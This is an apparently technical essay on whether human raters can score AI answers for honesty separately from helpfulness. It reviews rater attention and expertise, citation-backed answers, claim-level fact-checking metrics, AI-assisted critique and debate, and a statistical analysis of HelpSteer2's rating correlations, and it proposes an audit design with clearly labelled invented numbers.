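Long texts make close reading less likely. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgements.

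Raters also miss errors when all the evidence is in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with the source text. The researchers used a language model to suggest possible errors, reviewed the suggestions themselves, and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. The task tested groundedness, so the earlier annotators needed no outside knowledge, but comparing every statement with the source is slow.

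Checking facts on the web is even slower. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to use Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for marking the errors in two answers. The median rater earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the rater had to read the request and both answers and check each answer for at least seven kinds of error. They probably could not also have looked up more than one or two claims.

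More reliable verdicts cost far more. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked each claim from language models' answers and recorded the web page and passage they relied on. This cost about $7.50 per claim, and one answer can contain many claims. When two more people later judged 50 of the claims from the recorded passages, all the verdicts agreed on 94% of them.

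Press reports suggest that many professional raters have little time to check claims. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI company through a recruitment platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues earned nothing for tasks that ran over. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who work for such platforms, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay.

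These accounts come from workers who agreed to talk to reporters, and neither article measures how accurate the ratings were. But if raters lose the whole payment when they run over time, they have an incentive to skip web searches that might reveal false claims.

Some raters stop judging the answers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports on a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. That person's honesty ratings would contain no information about honesty, however carefully the developer worded the question.

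### Missing knowledge

Raters still make many mistakes when they are given more time and money. The raters in the Gemini test were paid by the hour and could search the web, but they got about a quarter of the sentences wrong. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least certain, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

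The bonus may have helped on the hardest material. On sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, raters with the bonus were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for raters without it. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons, so it is weak evidence. Overall, these raters seem to have lacked skill or knowledge more than motivation, which would also explain why accuracy was higher after the pool had practised.

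Employers sometimes give raters work that they aren't equipped to judge. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report on people who rated Gemini's answers for the contractor GlobalLogic. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Under the new ones, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. One rater objected that skipping had been a way of passing the task to someone better.

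Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. This is a fair defence of helpfulness ratings, since a layperson can tell whether a medical answer is clear and well organised, but it doesn't work for honesty ratings. A rater who understands the introduction to an answer about drug interactions but not the dosages can judge only the introduction, where a false claim would do the least harm. The note would help only if the developer treated it like a "cannot judge" mark.

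Companies also hire specialists. Infobae reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States to evaluate AI answers. But specialists don't automatically check what they read. When ten researchers assessed AI answers about scholarly papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one checked the citations without being prompted.

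## Giving raters sources, time, expertise and AI help

Raters who lack time or knowledge can still judge an answer well if someone else has done part of the checking. The developer can train the model to supply its evidence, split the answer into claims small enough to look up, hire people who know the subject, or have another model point out likely mistakes. All of these methods cost money, and raters will still believe some false claims.

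### Answers that quote their sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search the web, follow links, and copy passages from pages. It then wrote an answer from those passages and cited them.

Raters saw the passages beside the answer and did not have to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues asked them whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable source backed it up or that it was common knowledge. This changed the question from whether a claim was true to whether the source supported it, which is called groundedness. A rater who doesn't know how many electors there are can still see that "270 electors" doesn't match a passage that gives 538.

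In the full procedure, a rater read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, marked how well supported each claim was, and then did the same for the second answer. They then compared the two on several criteria, including unsupported information, before making an overall choice. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes on average, more than three times as long as Hosking and colleagues' raters typically spent on a pair. At that pace, the roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours.

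The 56 raters were mostly graduates and were paid by the hour. They received a video and detailed written instructions, and completed a paid trial in which the researchers checked their work by hand. They agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, compared with 63% for Bai and colleagues' raters. But they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, about the same as Ouyang and colleagues' raters, who had no cited passages beside the answers. These figures measure agreement on which answer was better overall, so agreement about the facts alone may have been higher.

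In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave raters less to read. Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, writes a short answer followed by a quotation, which the software restricts to text that appears word for word in the source. The rater sees the answer in one box and the quotation, with the page's title, in another. The researchers instructed raters not to use Google and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

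Raters marked whether each of GopherCite's answers was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether it was supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). An answer could be one without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page to that effect. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

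Many people found even this narrower task hard. Menick and colleagues recruited graduates in the UK, tested the first 100 on 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and kept those who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113.

Raters judged GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of requests for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions where the preference model scored its answers lowest, those figures rose to more than 90% and 80%.

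DeepMind then applied the method to conversations with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google and show raters a short extract from a result (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found 78% of its answers plausible and supported. The researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a similar model that couldn't search. They judged 63% of Sparrow's answers plainly true and about 80% at least mostly true, while 44% of the other model's answers were plainly true. Trust was also higher for Sparrow, which the people who talked to it called trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the other model. Glaese and colleagues stress that the check was small and that anyone who tries to get wrong answers from Sparrow will easily find them.

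These results mostly show that the answers improved, not how many more false claims raters catch when they can see a quotation. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same false answers to some raters with the quotations and to others without.

### Supported claims that are false

Menick and colleagues measured how much "supported" can differ from "true". They ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters judged the same answers without the quotations but with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was among those rated plausible and supported, at least 62% of the answers with that rating, or 36.9% of all answers, were false. A developer using "supported" as the honesty rating would have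 rewarded all of these false answers.

TruthfulQA's questions are designed to mislead models, so this share would be lower for ordinary questions. Some of the failures are also silly. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so better instructions might have prevented some of these mistakes. But requiring a quote also encourages them. Few web pages deny that Red Bull gives people wings, so the false answer is easier to support.

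The sources that raters see can be wrong. Sparrow often found convincing search results to support answers on medical and financial topics, partly because Glaese and colleagues did not block forums. WebGPT's raters had to consider how reliable the references were, yet the model still told one questioner that you "can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved websites would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia has errors and no list would cover every subject.

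Selective quotation is harder to catch, because the source can be sound and the quotation accurate. If a model quotes a study that several other teams failed to replicate, the rater sees only the study. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. The honesty rating can then become a measure of approval again, with the selected evidence persuading the rater.

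A quotation can also mislead a rater who reads quickly. Suppose the fluent election answer came with a passage from the government's page saying that a candidate needs at least 270 electors to win. The rater would see 270 in both the answer and the quotation, and might not notice that the answer gives it as the total number of electors.

Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher. Proving this would take a list of every president's occupations. Raters who follow the instructions would mark such claims as unsupported, and the model would learn to avoid them.

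### Checking one claim at a time

Long answers contain many claims, and a rater who gives one score for all of them has to decide how much each error matters. *FActScore* (2023) replaces that judgement with a count. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method first splits a text into "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each statement against a chosen source. The score for a text y is:

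f(y) = claims in y that the source supports / all claims in y

Here is a shortened version of the fluent election answer: "The Electoral College chooses the president. Each state has as many electors as it has members of the House, and Washington, D.C. has three. There are 270 electors in all, and a candidate needs at least 250 of them. In 48 states, the winner takes all the electoral votes." It contains six claims to check against the government's page.

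| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The Electoral College chooses the president | Yes |
| A state has as many electors as members of the House | No, the page adds its senators |
| Washington, D.C. has three electors | Yes |
| There are 270 electors in all | No, there are 538 |
| A candidate needs at least 250 electors to win | No, at least 270 |
| In 48 states, the winner takes all the electoral votes | Yes |

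The source supports three of the six claims, so the score is 50%. A rater who checks each claim separately is less likely to be swayed by how smoothly the explanation reads.

The count has its own weaknesses. It ignores whatever the answer leaves out, so an answer with a single true claim scores 100%. It also averages only over the questions that a model answers, so, as *FActScore* acknowledges, a model can raise its score by abstaining too often. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tried to correct for short answers by choosing a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

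- precision P = supported claims / all claims
- recall R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

*FactAlign* (2024) uses this measure with K set to 100. For an answer as short as this one, K = 6 is more sensible.

| Version of the election answer | Supported | Not supported | Precision | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| One true claim only | 1 | 0 | 100% | 29% |
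| The three true claims only | 3 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| As written, plus four obvious truths | 7 | 3 | 70% | 82% |

F1@6 penalises the very short answer, as intended, but it gives the highest score to the padded answer, which still contains all three false numbers. This happens because the metric treats every claim as equally important, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* states explicitly. A developer could reduce the problem by capping the score of any answer with a false core claim, as Sprejer and colleagues did.

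The method also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for the number of electors, but much less reasonable for the fluent answer's conclusion that the voting threshold explains gridlock in American politics, because a single page rarely settles a claim about causes.

Doing all this by hand is expensive. The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* cost $7.50 per claim, so checking the six claims would cost $45. Wei and colleagues therefore automated the work in a system called SAFE. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, searches Google, and decides from the results whether the claim is supported.

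The researchers compared SAFE with crowd raters on about 16,000 claims and found that the two agreed 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. If that sample was typical, the crowd was wrong on about 21% of all the claims and SAFE on about 7%, not counting claims that both got wrong. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd raters.

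Automated verdicts still depend on which sources the system searches. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches of Wikipedia and compared the two versions. Their counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The second figure is still high, but it shows less agreement about the claims that matter most to an honesty rating. "Not supported" can also mean only that the search found nothing. A developer who wants raters to make the final decision can give them just the unsupported claims to check, which takes far less time than checking everything.

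### Experts and longer sessions

Some answers need a rater who already knows the subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia collected from more than 6,400 raters. Raters of science and maths answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and briefly explained their choice. The researchers encouraged raters to check claims on the web but didn't let them use language models.

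Agreement was high, as measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.894 for science and maths, 0.897 for code, and 0.896 for general questions, whose raters needed no specialist qualification. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of expert knowledge, though expertise may still help, since the specialist questions may have been harder.

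The researchers also raised agreement by filtering the data. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five engineers rate two pieces of code at 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, and the last two rate it negatively because they spotted a serious bug in the second piece. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 1, and the dataset records that the second piece is better. Removing outliers makes sense for matters of taste, but here it discards the ratings of the only two engineers who noticed the bug.

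They also removed any pair for which at least one rater chose "neither response is valid". That is sensible for a dataset about which answer is better, but a dataset of honesty ratings needs examples in which both answers are false. A developer collecting honesty ratings should keep those pairs and send any well-sourced report of a false claim to another expert, no matter how many raters missed it.

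The evidence that extra time helps is weaker. WebGPT's raters had about ten minutes per comparison, but they also had references, training and hourly pay, so it isn't clear what the time contributed. Jain and colleagues' raters had time to search the web and still made many mistakes. Nakano and colleagues observe that checking an answer without references often takes expertise even with a search engine, so extra time probably helps most when the rater knows what to look for.

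Giving experts time to judge answers is expensive. Outlier advertises rates of up to $180 an hour for doctors. At that rate, one ten-minute comparison costs $30, and three independent opinions cost $90. Few developers would pay that for every answer, so they have to choose which answers to send to experts, such as those that other raters mark "cannot judge".

### Critiques and debates by AI

A model can help a rater decide where to look by writing a critique that points out specific flaws in an answer, or by explaining why a claim is true or false. Glaese and colleagues describe the early evidence as mixed. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, while Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that explanations did not make people more accurate. The results may differ because a rater can check a critique of a summary against the original text,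 but may have to take an explanation on trust.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true. People who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as people who used search results, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than with search results. Adding explanations to search results didn't help either.

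This is a serious problem for an honesty rating, because the model that helps the rater may make the same factual errors as the model that wrote the answer. The explanation would then tend to be wrong about the claims where the rater most needs help. A developer can reduce this risk by using a different model to help the rater, or by giving that model sources that the one that wrote the answer didn't have.

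Jain and colleagues (2025) also gave some of their raters an AI assistant, which made them more accurate. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and the evidence it had selected. For an honesty rating, then, the assistant should find the relevant passage and leave the verdict to the rater. It could still quote selectively, because it chooses the passage.

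Debate is meant to deal with selective quotation. Two models argue for opposite answers, each can point out what the other left out, and a rater picks the winner. If one model quotes a study, the other can quote the failed replications. Menick and colleagues suggest that debate could also handle claims that something never happened. The opponent can defeat the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher by naming one who was, and the rater accepts the claim if the opponent can't.

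*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debating models could read but the judges couldn't. Software confirmed which of the models' quotations were genuine. People who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had firm opinions. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate between two models than after talking to a single model.

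These are the most encouraging results for any kind of AI help, but the conditions were favourable. In the experiment with stories, a single text contained the answer, and the software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. For an ordinary answer, the source is the whole web, and both debaters may cite pages that look equally reliable. Debate also assumes that the model defending the truth knows it, so if neither model knows that there are 538 electors, the rater will hear two arguments about the wrong numbers.

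Following an argument takes time as well. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion in which four of them tried to decide whether one of Sparrow's replies was good. One misread the reply, a second corrected the mistake, and another then found a flaw the others had missed. The researchers expect subtle cases to need this kind of exchange, so the rater has to read much more than the original answer.

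### Which aid suits which claim

The best aid depends on what would show that the claim is false.

| Kind of claim | What can settle it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date or a number | A quotation from a reliable source | The quotation is about something else, or the source is wrong |
| A claim that something never happened | A debate in which the opponent looks for a counterexample | The opponent misses one that exists |
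| A medical judgement | A specialist with sources and enough time, if the evidence is clear | Specialists disagree, or the answer depends on details about the patient |
| A forecast | None of these aids when the rater sees the answer | Raters reward a confident tone or a persuasive argument |
| A statement about the model's own actions | A log of what the system did | The rater never sees the log |
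| A statement about the model's own beliefs | None of these aids | Raters reward answers that sound sincere |

Raters can easily overlook statements about actions, even though these are easy to check. Glaese and colleagues wrote explicit rules against false ones, such as a model's claim to have a body or to act in the real world, because raters might not otherwise have penalised them.

A rater can check the facts a forecast starts from, but not whether it will come true. Even knowing the outcome helps little in judging a single forecast, because calibration can only be measured over many. These aids also don't show raters what the model believes, so Glaese and colleagues described their goal as making Sparrow "correct" and not "honest". They thought honesty would require other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings.

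## Testing whether the two ratings measure different things

A developer who collects separate scores for honesty and helpfulness should check whether raters treat them as separate. The obvious way is to measure the correlation between the scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to check this for Nvidia's successor to the first HelpSteer dataset. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the first dataset.

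### How Nvidia collected the scores

About 1,000 people in the US scored answers from 0 to 4 on the same five qualities as before. Each rater scored two answers to the same request, one after the other, which the researchers hoped would make the scores reflect the difference between the answers. At least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored the answer, and the researchers kept the scores from the three raters who agreed most.

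The researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, they removed about 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness scores were still too far apart. In all, they discarded about half of the ratings, which left 21,362 answers to 10,681 requests.

The table shows how well raters agreed at each stage, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, and how closely each final score followed helpfulness.

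| Score | Agreement at first | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

### How high the correlation could go

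Even if raters thought correctness and helpfulness were the same thing, the two scores would not match perfectly, because people make random mistakes. To judge whether 0.943 is high, we need to know how much these mistakes affect the scores.

Averaging several raters reduces the noise. If single raters agree at a level r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average over k raters:

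R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three raters and an agreement of 0.79, R is 2.37/2.58, or about 0.92. This is the correlation we would expect between the average of these three raters and the average of three similar raters. When two scores are equally reliable, the standard correction for noise divides their correlation by R, which gives 0.943/0.92, or about 1.03.

No correlation can exceed 1, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The correction assumes that a rater's mistakes on one score are unrelated to their mistakes on the other, but the same people gave both scores. A rater who misreads an answer and likes it too much will probably score it too high on both, which raises the correlation.

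The agreement figure is also inflated, because the researchers kept the raters who agreed most. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. Raters chose between the two answers after scoring them, and agreement between their raw choices was only 0.489. Removing outliers raised it to 0.843 without changing any ratings. Nvidia also removed outliers for HelpSteer3-Preference.

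Weighted kappa only approximates reliability. It falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order.

We can allow for shared mistakes. If both averages have reliability R, the observed correlation is:

observed correlation = R × t + (1 − R) × s

Here t is the correlation between the average scores that a very large group of similar raters would give on the two questions, and s is the correlation between their random mistakes on them. Suppose the mistakes are completely shared, so s is 1. With R at 0.92, t is (0.943 − 0.08)/0.92, or about 0.94. If we use the initial agreement on helpfulness instead, R drops to 0.72, and t is still about 0.92.

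So a large group of these raters would hardly have separated correctness from helpfulness, even on assumptions that favour a difference. But t describes only what raters would agree on, and they may agree on something false.

### Factuality, halo or wording

Wang and colleagues think factuality now drives helpfulness ratings. Stronger models wrote almost uniformly coherent answers, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so raters had little besides correctness to tell them apart. This is plausible, since a false answer is rarely much help. The guidelines also describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so a careful rater should lower it for a false claim.

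The coherence scores offer some evidence that raters' general opinion of an answer did not colour every score. If it had, coherence would presumably have correlated strongly with helpfulness, but the correlation was only 0.498, or about 0.62 after the standard correction for noise. This evidence is limited because nearly every answer scored high for coherence, which left little variation to compare.

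The rise from 0.853 to 0.943 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one person scored each answer in the first HelpSteer, and averaging three people's scores would raise the correlation even if raters judged as before. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which had people rate conversations with audio models, shows how much averaging can raise a correlation. Ratings of how well a model understood the user had a correlation of 0.669 with overall satisfaction across 776 conversations, and 0.949 across the averages for seven models. The answers in HelpSteer2 also varied more in helpfulness than those in the first dataset, which tends to raise correlations.

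A halo effect, in which raters assume that an answer they like is correct, could produce the same figures. In the first HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness. Either raters cared about almost nothing except correctness when they scored helpfulness, or their overall opinion of an answer influenced their correctness scores.

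A comparison within HelpSteer2 suggests that the correctness and helpfulness ratings overlap. Raters' choices between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness scores, and both are supposed to measure which answer is better overall. Correctness scores correlated with helpfulness scores at least as strongly. The comparison is rough because the first correlation uses differences between answers, while the second uses scores for single answers.

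The wording probably contributed too, because raters still scored correctness and completeness together. In the four scored examples the researchers published from their guidelines, the helpfulness and correctness scores never differ by more than one point. One answer, which blames eczema on a tainted body and soul, gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness. None of the four is a useful answer with a serious factual error, which is the case where raters most need guidance.

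Raters could tick one box on the form for incorrect information and another for missing key information, so a developer could separate falsehood from omission and compare each with helpfulness. Raters could also mark themselves as unsure when they couldn't verify key information. If correctness follows helpfulness as closely on those answers as on the others, the scores probably reflect a general impression, since the raters had said they couldn't check.

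Evidence from a different dataset is mixed. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in 2023. People perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative", while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. This suggests they judged by appearance, but longer answers may really be more informative, and the density of numbers and names is a crude measure of factual content.

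Chen and colleagues also found that people who prioritized an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other people had perceived as strong on it. The association disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with a different attribute. People can therefore perceive separate qualities to some extent, despite the halo effect.

A single correlation can also hide rare but important disagreements. The published averages and spreads imply that the squared gap between the two HelpSteer2 scores averages about 0.19. The scores could differ by one point on about 19% of answers and match on the rest, but the average would fit about as well if 2% of answers had a three-point gap and the rest had none. Those 2% could be the useful but false answers that an honesty rating is meant to catch.

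### Tests with known facts

To find out why the scores overlap, the developer has to know which claims are true and vary the other qualities of the responses. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models for the halo effect in this way. The model judges one quality of something twice, first with no other information and then after reading praise or criticism of an unrelated quality. If the judgement shifts, the praise or criticism caused it. The same method works for human raters.

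| Test | Set-up | Result that would show an approval signal |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs | A useful answer with a false claim and a thin answer without one | The useful false answer gets the higher honesty score |
| Changed tone | The same claims written confidently and hesitantly | The confident version scores higher even when its claims are false |
| Planted errors | A correct answer with one claim changed to a false one | The honesty score hardly falls |
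| Expert-checked sample | Ordinary answers with gold labels | Among answers that experts found false, honesty scores still rise with helpfulness |
| Separate raters | One group scores honesty and another scores helpfulness | The scores stay closely correlated on answers chosen so that truth and usefulness are unrelated |

**Opposed pairs.** The test could start with the election pair, but a short true answer would work better than the abstention. Whether the abstention is honest depends on what the model knows, while "The Electoral College chooses the president, and a candidate needs 270 votes" is true whoever writes it. The developer will probably have to write most of these pairs, since they may be rare in ordinary data.

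People's impressions of a model don't always match the accuracy of the work they do with it. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) had people solve crosswords with help from one of four language models. Those who used TextBabbage rated it fairly positively but had the least accurate solutions. The models are now very old, but the design is still useful because a crossword has known answers.

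**Changed tone.** The developer will usually have to write the hesitant versions too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, unless the researchers changed the instructions, only 5% of answers from the models it tested in 2023 expressed any confidence or doubt.

For this test, raters have to judge only whether any claim in the answer is false, which should not depend on tone. If they also judge whether the answer expresses the right amount of doubt, the honesty score should change with the tone.

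The test should include true and false claims, with some of each stated plainly and some hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI system accepted 59% of its wrong statements when it stated them plainly. When the researchers added hedges to only the wrong statements, acceptance of those fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed. The test involved only 36 hedged errors. Because every hedged statement was wrong, people may have become warier of hedging rather than better at spotting errors. A rater who distrusts all hedging would do well on such a test but would penalise honest doubt elsewhere.

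Rewriting an answer can easily change more than its tone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which tests how preference models respond to length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both.

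Even this doesn't guarantee that the facts stay the same. In one of their examples, the short answer mentions that exercise reduces stress, while the long version adds a claim about cortisol levels. For an honesty test, somebody has to check the claims in both versions.

The test also needs to control for length. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from research papers that contained a "rather than" clause and compared each with a version that left the clause out. All four preference models they tested scored the original higher on average. Replacing the clause with other text of about the same length still produced between 54% and 70% of the gain. Hedges add words, so the confident version of an answer needs neutral text added to match the length of the hedged one.

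A good set of planted errors ranges from obvious to subtle. For example, the developer could change the number of US presidential electors from 538 to 50 in one answer and to 535 in another. No rater should see both the original and the altered version, because comparing them would reveal the error. The set also needs unaltered answers, since a rater who marks everything as false would catch every planted error.

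Planted errors may not resemble the plausible ones that models make, so the developer should also have experts check a random sample of ordinary answers. At the $7.50 per claim mentioned earlier, checking 200 answers with six claims each would cost $9,000. Answers that the experts find false should get low honesty scores, however useful they seem. If honesty scores rise with helpfulness among these answers, raters are either rewarding something other than truth or scoring how serious each error is. The experts can distinguish between these explanations by grading the seriousness of the errors.

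A developer can run a version of the separate-rater test on existing data. HelpSteer2 had at least three people score each answer, so someone with the individual ratings could correlate one person's correctness scores with another person's helpfulness scores for the same answers. If that correlation is much lower than the one between a single person's two scores, part of the overlap between the ratings comes from individual raters' impressions.

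A high correlation between different people's ratings doesn't show that the ratings measure honesty, because a fluent answer can give everyone the same false impression. The halo effect Hosking and colleagues saw when answers didn't fit the request was probably a shared false impression too, since their raters broadly agreed in scoring those answers lower for factual accuracy. The test therefore needs answers chosen so that true ones are no more useful than false ones.

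### A small audit

A developer can combine several of these tests. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer picks 50 factual questions and writes four answers to each. One is full and clear, another is thin and clumsy, and the other two are copies of these with one claim in each made false. Three people score each of the 200 answers for honesty from 0 to 4, and nobody sees two answers to the same question. A separate group scores helpfulness, to confirm that the full answers seem more useful.

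| Invented average honesty scores | No false claim | One false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full and clear | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Thin and clumsy | 2.3 | 1.9 |

A false claim lowers the score by 0.4, while thin and clumsy writing lowers it by 1.2. If scores typically vary by about one point from answer to answer, the margin of error on each effect is roughly 0.3. The raters therefore noticed some of the errors, but the writing affected their scores about three times as much, so this honesty rating mostly measures approval. The full answer with a false claim scores 0.8 points higher than the thin true one, so a model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the false answer.

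Suppose the developer now gives raters a relevant source passage, asks only whether any claim is false, and repeats the audit with new raters.

| Invented average scores after the change | No false claim | One false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full and clear | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Thin and clumsy | 3.3 | 1.3 |

A false claim now lowers the score by about two points, and poor writing lowers it by about 0.35. The true answer with little detail scores 1.7 points higher than the detailed false one. A small halo effect probably remains, but the score mostly measures truth.

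Honesty ratings might correlate strongly with helpfulness ratings on ordinary answers both before and after the change, because many false answers are also unhelpful. A developer who looked only at that correlation could miss the improvement.

The audit answers should be mixed into the raters' normal work without a label, since people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully. The result applies only to the kinds of claims in the audit. Raters who catch wrong numbers when they have a source to check against may still accept a false causal explanation.

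The developer should also run the same answers through the preference model, because it can respond to style more strongly than raters do. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the preference models trained on human and other preference data disagreed with it more than half the time.

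Vague answers are a particular risk for an honesty score because they contain fewer claims that anyone could show to be false. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague answers less for this reason. An audit should therefore include some vague answers and score their helpfulness separately to show what the user loses from the vagueness.

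## Training preference models on two ratings and combining the scores

RLHF needs a single reward for each answer, so a developer who has collected two ratings must combine them. They can pool both kinds of judgement before training a preference model, or predict each rating separately and then apply a rule to the two predictions. Predicting them separately lets the developer change the rule after training, but it achieves little if the two ratings almost always agree.

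### One score from pooled comparisons

The simplest design trains an ordinary preference model on both kinds of comparison. For each pair of answers, training minimises a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the other, and large when the scores are in the wrong order. The developer adds the losses from the two datasets and picks a weight λ for the honesty comparisons:

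L_total = L_helpfulness + λ × L_honesty

Suppose the election pair is in both datasets, and raters picked the fluent answer for helpfulness and the abstention for honesty. The labels contradict each other, and the total loss is smallest when the abstention scores ln λ points above the fluent answer. The two answers therefore score the same when λ = 1, and the abstention leads by 1.1 points when λ = 3. You can't tell from these scores that one answer was more useful and the other more honest, and changing λ requires training the preference model again.

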